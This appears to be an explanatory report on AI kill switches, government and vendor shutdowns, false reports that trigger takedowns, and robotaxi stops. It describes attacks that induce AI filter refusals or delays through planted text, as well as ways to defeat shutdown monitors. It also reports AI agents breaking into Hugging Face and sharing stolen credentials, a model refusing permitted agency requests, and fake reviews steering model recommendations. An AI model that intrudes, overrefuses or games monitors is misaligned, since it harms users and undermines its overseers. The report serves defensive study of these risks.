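Both sides agree that the order followed a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

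*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyber weapon, and that the administration reluctantly turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting a consumer product's availability ahead of safety.

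Anthropic described a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The vulnerabilities the technique found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. By 30 June the company had tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could reproduce the report's most serious result, a demonstration of how to exploit one vulnerability.

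Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Its 12 June statement had also mentioned only the discovery of vulnerabilities, not the exploit. But Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved came to think the document behind the alarm was misleading. If weaker models could do the same work, withdrawing Fable 5 gave little protection while those models stayed available, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them.

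The charge that Anthropic refused to act is harder to assess, because in its 12 June statement and 30 June post the company did not address the claim that officials had first asked it to fix the flaw. Anthropic built the new classifier in less than three weeks, so the government can fairly ask why it didn't start sooner. Anthropic would probably answer that no model is immune to jailbreaks. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially halt across the industry.

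### The likely legal basis

The government has not published its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, thinks the government probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover "technology" as well as physical goods. If a company in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreigner there, this counts as an export to the foreigner's home country.

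New export rules normally require public notice and comment. The Commerce Department can avoid this by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular export. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, and HSF Kramer names Nvidia as a recipient. The 2026 order was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

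Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible, but its strength depends on what the government was trying to control.

| What the order controls | Legal basis | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, the numbers that let someone run a copy | Strong, because the weights are themselves technology | Foreign employees who can reach the weights, but not ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Arguable, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who ask for such help |
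| Any use of the model over the internet | Weak, because export rules have not traditionally covered foreign use of online software | All foreign users |

Anthropic says the directive covered all use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't reach that far. Commerce could defend a total ban as a precaution, arguing that nobody could rely on the safeguards to block the dangerous answers. That defence depends on how serious the jailbreak was. Even the narrowest version, which would bar foreign employees from the weights, could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

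Anthropic complied and negotiated rather than testing these arguments in court, and it had both models back in 19 days, sooner than most lawsuits are resolved. With a 90-minute deadline, a company has to decide whether to obey before a court can rule on whether it has to. Anthropic's customers got no notice, whereas Virginia's self-help law requires 45 days.

The company did not object to the government having some power of this kind. Two days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. He wanted that power to depend on outside assessment and to include protection against political favouritism.

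### Sorting users by nationality

The order allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company turned the models off for them too because it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time.

The order barred people based on citizenship, but an internet address shows only roughly where someone is. The order applied to a Canadian working in Chicago but not to an American on holiday in Paris. Many requests also reach Anthropic through other companies' software, which may not pass on any information about the user.

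An imperfect check would not have helped much. Suppose a model has 200 million users, half of them foreign nationals, and a check identifies 99% of the foreign nationals. A million people would still have access that the order forbids. A company that risks penalties for each of them will probably prefer to turn the model off.

A provider that wants to cut off only some users has to collect the information that tells them apart before the order arrives. Knowing who the users are can also help restore access. The government let some users have Mythos 5 back before Fable 5 returned, even though Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, presumably because those users were a small group of organisations that the government could vet.

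Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises other AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need similar controls. These checks could spare Americans in another shutdown, but users would have to give up some privacy. They would also make it practical to cut off only foreigners, and a cutoff that Americans didn't notice could last much longer. In June American customers lost access too, and Rozenshtein notes that the government had its own reason to settle quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

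### Was it a kill switch against allies?

European politicians reacted within hours. The French MP Philippe Latombe called the order a clear case of a "kill switch" and said it disproved claims that Washington would never cut off Europe's digital services. Bruno Retailleau, a presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be unplugged overnight. A spokesperson for the European Commission said the episode showed the need for more technological sovereignty.

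Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks they misread it. According to press reports, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from all users, including Americans. It then needed a legal tool it could use at once. Sanctions law requires a national emergency with a largely foreign source. The Defense Production Act is mainly for making companies produce things, and no agency has the power to recall AI software. Export controls were available, but they only restrict foreigners. On this view, that is why the order mentioned foreigners, and the government was content with a shutdown that affected everyone.

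Christakis is persuasive about the shutdown, though he relies on press accounts of what officials wanted. His argument fits the restart less well. The government may simply have found American organisations easier to vet, but some of them could use Mythos 5 again from 26 June while foreign organisations, including those in allied countries, had to wait.

He also accepts much of the criticism. Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous, since the order didn't restrict an American criminal but barred a French engineer protecting a hospital. Whatever the motive, one government had withdrawn a tool from the whole world on evidence it didn't publish.

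The documented harm is modest. Legion, a legal technology company, sued the US government, saying that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly damaged its business. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were already relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Mythos 5 was only three days old, so those governments had probably been using an earlier version. Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. Christakis argues that European banks and hospitals need such models to find weaknesses before attackers do. That is a good reason to worry about a longer cutoff, but he doesn't identify an attack that succeeded because of this one.

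### The Pentagon's fear of a supplier's veto

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. The Pentagon held that a private company should not decide how the military uses a lawful tool.

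At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Both allowed up to six months to phase Claude out, so the Pentagon planned to keep using it in the meantime.

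The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo dated 2 March, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) addresses this claim.

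Anthropic replied that it had no such switch. It delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, which runs it on systems Anthropic cannot enter. After delivery, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. In his next declaration, a week after the first, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

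A supplier can get in a customer's way without a remote switch, however, and some of the Pentagon's other worries had more behind them:

- **The model can refuse a task.** In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.
- **A new version can contain a hidden flaw.** The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests could miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. The same is true of other companies' models, and the government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than they are.
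- **A contract can require permission.** Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its restrictions. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those restrictions, but waiting for a supplier's answer during an operation could still be dangerous.

The Pentagon could also cite the Starlink outage that Elon Musk reportedly ordered in Ukraine. But Starlink depends on SpaceX to keep providing the service, while a model already installed on the military's own systems keeps running without its developer's involvement.

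### Two courts, two results

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in California. She held that the law Hegseth used targets covert sabotage, not a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed the company that they were "very close" to a deal, which she cited as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage. She wrote that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not impose these wider penalties.

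Hegseth had also made a designation under a 2018 supply chain law, which Anthropic challenged in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought that financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of the military's choice of AI during a war. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas suggested they could "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time" because the model would still be unpredictable. The government's lawyer said the main issue was trust.

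On 25 September the court upheld this designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. He noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential. It left the president and the secretary to balance the risks.

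The different laws explain only part of the disagreement. Lin treated the Pentagon as a customer that could have bought from somebody else, while Katsas treated it as a military that had to be able to rely on its tools in wartime. Neither needed to find that Anthropic could turn Claude off remotely. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

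### Who can stop a copy

The Pentagon feared that a supplier would cut off a government's access to AI, but the cutoff that happened was ordered by a government. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because customers used it through services that the company could withdraw. It could not have done the same to the copies of Claude on the military's own systems.

A week before the June order, a White House memorandum on AI and national security required agencies to ensure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic do to allied governments what the memorandum was meant to prevent vendors from doing to the United States. The two policies are consistent if their only purpose is to protect American interests, but an ally that reads the memorandum has good reason to want the same protection for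 itself.

That would be difficult to get from an American company. The ally would need its own copy of the model, including the weights, and exporting weights is the part of the business that US law can most clearly forbid. The ally would also risk running a flawed model for longer. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw, Anthropic could withdraw the model from its ordinary customers that evening, but the ally's copy would keep running until the ally stopped it.

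## False reports and false alarms that trigger a shutdown

An attacker can stop a system without access to its controls by giving an honest operator a reason to use them. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, which followed a report from Amazon, showed that a single report can have large consequences. An attacker can mislead the operator with a false complaint, forged network traffic or text written to look dangerous. The operator, or a program acting for the operator, then sends a genuine stop command, which passes authentication. The attacker only has to know what evidence the operator acts on and how little the operator checks it first.

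### Copyright takedowns

American copyright law has run a system of this kind since 1998, when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the steps:

1. **Notice.** A copyright owner or their agent writes to the company that hosts or links to the material. They identify the work and the alleged copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
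2. **Removal.** The company promptly removes the material or blocks access to it, then tells the user who posted it.
3. **Counter-notice.** The user can object by stating, under penalty of perjury, that they believe the removal was a mistake. They must give their name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
4. **Waiting period.** The company restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the sender of the notice sues the user first.
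5. **Penalty.** Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation can owe damages, costs and legal fees.

The user takes a bigger legal risk than the sender. The sender swears under penalty of perjury only that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner, not that the material infringes.

Companies don't have to comply with a notice, but those that do are protected from paying damages for what their users post. Suppose a host earns $5 a year from a page and would owe $5,000 if it kept the page up and a court found infringement. If the chance of such a ruling is above 0.1%, the expected damages exceed a year's income from the page. Paying a lawyer $200 to review the claim would use up 40 years of that income. The host therefore saves money by removing the page without checking the claim, and the user bears most of the harm if the removal was a mistake.

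The volume of requests also discourages checking. Google (2023) said in a court filing that it receives requests targeting more than 600 million web addresses a year and often has to rely on what the senders tell it. If employees spent one minute on each address, the work would take 10 million hours a year, the equivalent of more than 5,000 full-time staff.

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the best-known measurement of the resulting errors, though it is now a decade old. Law students checked by hand a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests made over six months. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In about one case in 25, the targeted material didn't match the copyrighted work at all, which suggests 4.5 million such errors in the full set. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, 70% raised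 serious questions. One person had sent 53% of that sample, and those requests were probably all invalid. Without them, the questionable share would be about 36%.

The "questionable" category includes notices that identified a work poorly or overlooked a possible fair-use defence, so a questionable notice isn't necessarily malicious. All the requests in the main sample appeared to come from automated systems. Google helped fund the study but didn't direct it. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that news coverage had applied the 30% figure to all takedown requests, when the sample consisted mostly of notices to Google. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) notes that many researchers in this field have a particular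 interest in free expression, and calls for more data from rightsholders.

In 2016 Google acted on 97.5% of takedown requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*. If that rate applied to the study's sample, Google honoured at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it rejected was questionable. Newer figures measure volume rather than accuracy. By September 2024 Google had processed more than 9 billion requests, most of them legitimate, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns*.

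In November 2023 Google sued two men in Vietnam, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, who appeared to be connected with websites selling printed T-shirts. Google alleged that they had used at least 65 accounts to file false copyright takedown notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, mostly belonging to rival sellers, and suspected them of targeting another half a million. It said they had claimed to represent Amazon, Elon Musk and Taylor Swift, and had sometimes entered "this is funny game" as the company name.

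Google nevertheless removed many of the pages from its search results. Between August and December 2022, the men targeted more than 35,000 addresses belonging to one large advertiser. The advertiser's traffic fell during the Christmas shopping season, and Google estimated the lost revenue at more than $5 million for the advertiser and its sellers, and $2–3 million for itself.

The men never responded to the suit. In September 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment in *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024) and permanently barred the men from filing false notices or opening Google accounts. Google had originally sued for damages but sought only an end to the abuse when it requested the default judgment, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Requests Default Judgment Against DMCA Scammers*. The order will be hard to enforce against people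 abroad who have already opened dozens of accounts and filed their notices under false names.

### Complaints about innocent Tor relays

Tor is a network that hides who is visiting a website by passing traffic through a chain of servers called relays. Volunteers run the relays, and many rent them from commercial hosting companies, which may suspend a server after complaints about it. In October 2024 an attacker used such complaints to target Tor without breaking into any relay.

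The attack worked because the sender of an internet packet fills in its return address, and some networks let false addresses through. The attacker sent connection requests to machines across the internet, using the addresses of Tor relays as the source. Many of the machines' owners run software that detects such scanning and automatically sends a complaint to the apparent sender's hosting company. Hosts including OVH and Hetzner received complaints about servers that had not sent the requests, as the Tor Project's community lead, gus, explained in *Defending the Tor network* (2024).

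The complaints began on 20 October. Volunteers and the security company GreyNoise traced the forged packets, and the source was offline by 7 November. The attack temporarily took down a few relays but did not affect Tor's users. Some operators still had to persuade their hosts to reinstate their accounts. According to a reply in the Tor Project's *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, hosts would keep processing mistaken complaints for several more days.

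Both the complainants and the hosts could have spotted the forgery. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) says the complaints described failed login attempts. But a sender with a forged address can't normally get as far as a login, because the reply to the first packet goes to the real owner of the address. Detection software that waited for a completed connection before sending a complaint would have ignored the forged packets. A host could have checked its own traffic records, which would have shown that the relay hadn't sent them.

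### Setting off an AI model's safety filter

AI providers usually train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they often add a filter, typically a separate AI model, that can block a request or an answer. Both safeguards can also stop legitimate work. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes many mistaken refusals to training, in which models learn to refuse requests containing words from harmful examples, even words that are harmless in themselves. For example, a model might refuse a toxicologist's question because it shares vocabulary with a poisoner's.

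Hugging Face ran into this problem while investigating the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the intruders' activity with commercial AI models. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the providers' filters blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A company without the hardware or expertise to do that might have lost much more time.

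An attacker can also provoke refusals. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) studied attacks that insert a short phrase into the template that a user's software adds to every request. An attacker with full knowledge of Llama Guard 3, a publicly available filter, could make it block more than 97% of legitimate requests with phrases of about 30 characters. An attacker without that knowledge could still block between 51% and 87%, depending on where in the request the phrase was placed. The attack was much less effective on GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, which refused less than 16% of requests.

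The two defences they tested weakened the attack, but with them the filter caught fewer than 30% of the dangerous requests and blocked more than 10% of the safe ones. Someone who can alter a user's software can usually do worse than cause refusals, but this method is attractive because the user may blame an overcautious filter.

Later attacks do not need access to the user's software. Many AI systems search a collection of documents before answering, and *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants dangerous-looking text in that collection. When a user asked an innocent question, the search also returned the planted text, and the model refused to answer. The attack succeeded more than 60% of the time in many tests, but results varied widely. Against GPT-4, when the attacker knew nothing about the search system, it worked on 79% of the questions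 in one set and about 25% in two others. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) also reports that harmful text in retrieved documents could make models refuse harmless questions, with effects that depended on the model.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4o resisted their attack because it was better at reasoning. But better reasoning also creates a weakness. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied filters that reason about each action an AI agent proposes before deciding whether to allow it. Planted text that imitated the filter's own safety analysis made the filter write 13 to 63 times as much as usual before reaching a verdict. In one deployment, the delay grew up to 148-fold. Agents have to wait for the verdict, so one planted document can hold up every agent that shares the filter.

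This is much like jamming. An operator can set a time limit for the filter, but must then decide whether the agent goes ahead or halts when time runs out. Going ahead may let the attacker get a dangerous action past the filter, while halting means the attacker has stopped the agent. More capable filters sometimes did worse because they followed the planted text more closely.

A false safety warning can also make an agent reject particular businesses. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to recommend providers of services such as scuba diving and taxi rides. They added fake reviews that invented hazards at legitimate businesses and recommended a fictitious rival. The models chose the rival in 60% of cases, compared with 0.7% without the fake reviews. When the fake reviews alleged unethical conduct instead of hazards, the models chose the rival only 8%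 of the time, so most of the effect came from the safety claim. Fake reviews made up a quarter of those on the page, a proportion that favors the attacker, but a small business may have few genuine reviews to outweigh them.

### False alarms and automatic shutdown

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an "end goal of having fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" with the company's own AI systems. For now, staff decide whether to stop a system, and they must pause its activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

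Detection is already largely automatic. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and need more computing power. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff took another 30 minutes to decide, a dangerous agent could keep running for an hour. That would still have been fast enough to prevent the July break-in, because OpenAI's current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before it. But a faster agent might do serious damage within an hour, which is the best argument for automating the shutdown.

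The main difficulty is that dangerous sessions are rare, so even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector monitors a million sessions, ten of them dangerous, and that it catches 99% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the others. It will catch about ten dangerous sessions and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in a hundred is real. If staff spent 30 minutes on each alarm, they would need about 500 hours. If each alarm automatically shut down the model for everyone, a provider handling a million sessions a day would have to shut it down about every minute and a half.

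A second check helps a great deal. The one in the table confirms 99% of real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of false ones. The last row also includes 500 harmless sessions that an attacker designed to fool both checks.

| Stage | Dangerous sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After a second check | 9.8 | 10 | 49% |
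| After a second check, under attack | 9.8 | 510 | 2% |

As with paired safety sensors, the second row depends on the two checks making mistakes independently, and an attacker who finds text that fools both removes most of the benefit. OpenAI's several layers of investigators should reduce accidental false alarms in the same way, but the company would also need to measure how they perform when someone is deliberately trying to cause a false alarm. OpenAI says the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, but does not give a false-alarm rate.

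### Testing the remedies

A host that required reporters to identify themselves would also have to verify their identities. Copyright notices already require a signature and contact details, and the T-shirt sellers made theirs up. Verification takes time and could deter people with a good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee reporting a danger at their own company. Identification would have done little to protect Tor, because the complaints came from real networks whose owners had been deceived. When planted text sets off an AI filter, there may be no reporter to identify.

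Penalties have similar limits. Loren (2011) found that few people had sued over false copyright notices, and Techdirt still complained in *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024) that the penalty "has no real teeth". It applies only if the sender knew the claim was false, so a careless sender usually escapes. Some senders have had to pay. The law firm Finnegan describes a suit in which the blog host Automattic and a blogger won damages over a false notice against the blogger's post. On its takedown form, Google warns that one company paid more than $100,000 in costs and legal fees after targeting content protected by fair use. Penalties probably make established companies more careful, since they are easy to identify and have assets to lose.

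A fast appeal helps even when nobody can identify who sent the false report. The copyright procedure is too slow. A shop that loses its search listing in early December may not get it back until Christmas. Urban and colleagues also found that hosts considered the counter-notice impractical and that users rarely sent one. If the sender didn't confirm their identity within, say, two days, the host could restore the material immediately. Pirates would exploit this too, but only when the copyright owner failed to answer. A deposit that the sender loses if the report is false, or a pause that expires automatically, would also put more of the burden on the person who wants the shutdown.

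The most promising remedy is a partial stop while someone checks the evidence. The Tor relays under attack didn't need to log in to outside machines, so a host could have blocked those connections and left the rest of the relay's traffic alone. This would have stopped a guilty operator without affecting an innocent one. A company that runs AI agents could similarly pause one session and save its work, so that a false alarm delays the user by only half an hour.

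The check should use evidence that the attacker doesn't control. When Zendel and colleagues told their models to look for independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds, the attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%, but they tested this only against an attacker who did not adapt. One who did could plant the same story on several sites, much as the Tor attacker got many separate networks to complain about the same relay. A host's own traffic records are better evidence than any number of complaints, because outsiders would have to break into the host to change them.

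A partial stop is not enough when the danger has already spread. In July, OpenAI's agents were sharing stolen credentials and methods of attack on an improvised message board, so pausing one of them would have left the others running with everything it had found. A provider could let a single alarm pause a session automatically but require confirmation from its own records before shutting down a model for everyone. That requirement would delay a full shutdown somewhat in a real emergency, but it would make it much harder for an outsider to take the whole service offline with a few planted documents.

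## When stopping a system is itself the danger

A full shutdown is safe only if the surroundings can do without the system. A factory press that halts mid-stroke delays production, but other drivers may hit a driverless taxi that halts on a flyover. Anyone who calls "off" the safe state assumes that stopping won't endanger anything around the system, and an attacker can choose a moment when it will.

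### The minimal risk condition

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the automated vehicle industry's vocabulary, defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. To reach it, the vehicle may stop in its current path, leave the traffic lane first, or drive back to its depot.

The best choice depends on the place and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, a European glossary entry, describes how a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull onto the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might do better to stop immediately.

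The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading, because a stop can meet the definition without carrying the lowest possible risk. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS (2022), also noted that if the condition is whatever state the driving system can reach, any system that manages to stop has met the requirement. He proposed separating the *attainable* condition, the best the system can do in its present state, from the *expected* one, the best a working system could do with the same vehicle on the same road. If a collision with a deer blinds the sensors, stopping in the lane may be the best the car can do. Smith would still count this as a failure of the driving system, because the road and the rest of the car would have allowed it to reach the shoulder.

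### Waymo in San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road.

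Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, until about 5 p.m., when requests for checks rose far above their usual level and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for answers, adding to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and told the cars to park or return to their depots.

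A queue like this can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If each request took 30 seconds, the operators could answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, hardly any cars would wait. At 150, the backlog would grow by ten a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars would be waiting about two minutes each. The stationary cars would also slow the traffic around them, which could lead to more requests.

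Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. That averages about two stops per car. KQED and SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when they reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo said that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully.

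Even a few stopped cars can delay emergency crews. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. A city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

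Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department, told city supervisors that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car, but can't always get through. Even when they do get through, the remote operator sometimes can't move the car. Crews then have to move it themselves, as they did at least twice that night. The day before the hearing, a Waymo had blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas.

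Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they send fewer requests. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden surges and said it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not give the supervisors staffing numbers. These changes are more useful for another blackout than for other emergencies. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

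Waymo reduced its fleet ahead of a storm on 18 November and paused service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several cars still caused jams on flooded streets. But reducing a fleet before trouble starts leaves fewer cars that can be stranded.

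### Baidu in Wuhan

On 31 March 2026, many robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time in Wuhan, China. Police began receiving calls about cars blocking the roads at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, as Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports. Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, Gioino (2026) wrote in *Fortune*. The doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to step into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed inside for nearly two hours. Police said nobody was hurt, though the Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (2026) reported several rear-end collisions.

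Police blamed a "system failure". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was the more likely reason so many cars stopped together, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Phoenix Tech's commentary states more firmly that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and made a minimal risk stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily (2026), a Chinese financial technology site.

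If the communication theory is right, the cars behaved like the machine that halts when it stops receiving a signal, and anyone able to cut the link could have produced the same result. Stopping in traffic was also a clear failure by Smith's test. The roads were open and the cars could presumably still steer, so a working driving system would have moved them out of traffic.

Chinese regulators responded by suspending new licences for driverless vehicles, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that authorisations were in force again by late July. In August, some Wuhan residents could order an Apollo Go again, mostly in the suburbs. China has also adopted a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according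 to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). Phoenix Tech reports that the draft submitted for approval required a car to handle the situation with its onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

### The Cruise car that moved again

A car in trouble can do harm by getting itself out of the way without waiting for a human, even though the cases in San Francisco and Wuhan both suggest that it should. A robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did this in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, with terrible results. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from reports that Cruise commissioned.

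A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian, who ended up in a robotaxi's path. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software had lost track of her and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the software detected a wheel slipping; otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again.

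Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for those staff after the collision. He suggests that Cruise may have designed it to clear the road quickly because earlier robotaxis had drawn intense criticism for blocking traffic. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the collision, once officials had learned that the company had not told them plainly about the dragging.

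Waymo's cars waited too long for a human, and Cruise's did not wait at all. The two lessons are compatible because the cars faced different evidence. At a junction where the traffic lights are out, the driving rules are clear and a long wait blocks other people. After a car hits something that might be a person, moving can do irreversible harm, while a ten-second wait does little harm. A car could handle both situations by waiting when it may have misunderstood its immediate surroundings and otherwise moving out of the traffic. Software that has misunderstood a crash may not detect its mistake, so a collision alone should trigger the wait.

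### Stopping the cars on purpose

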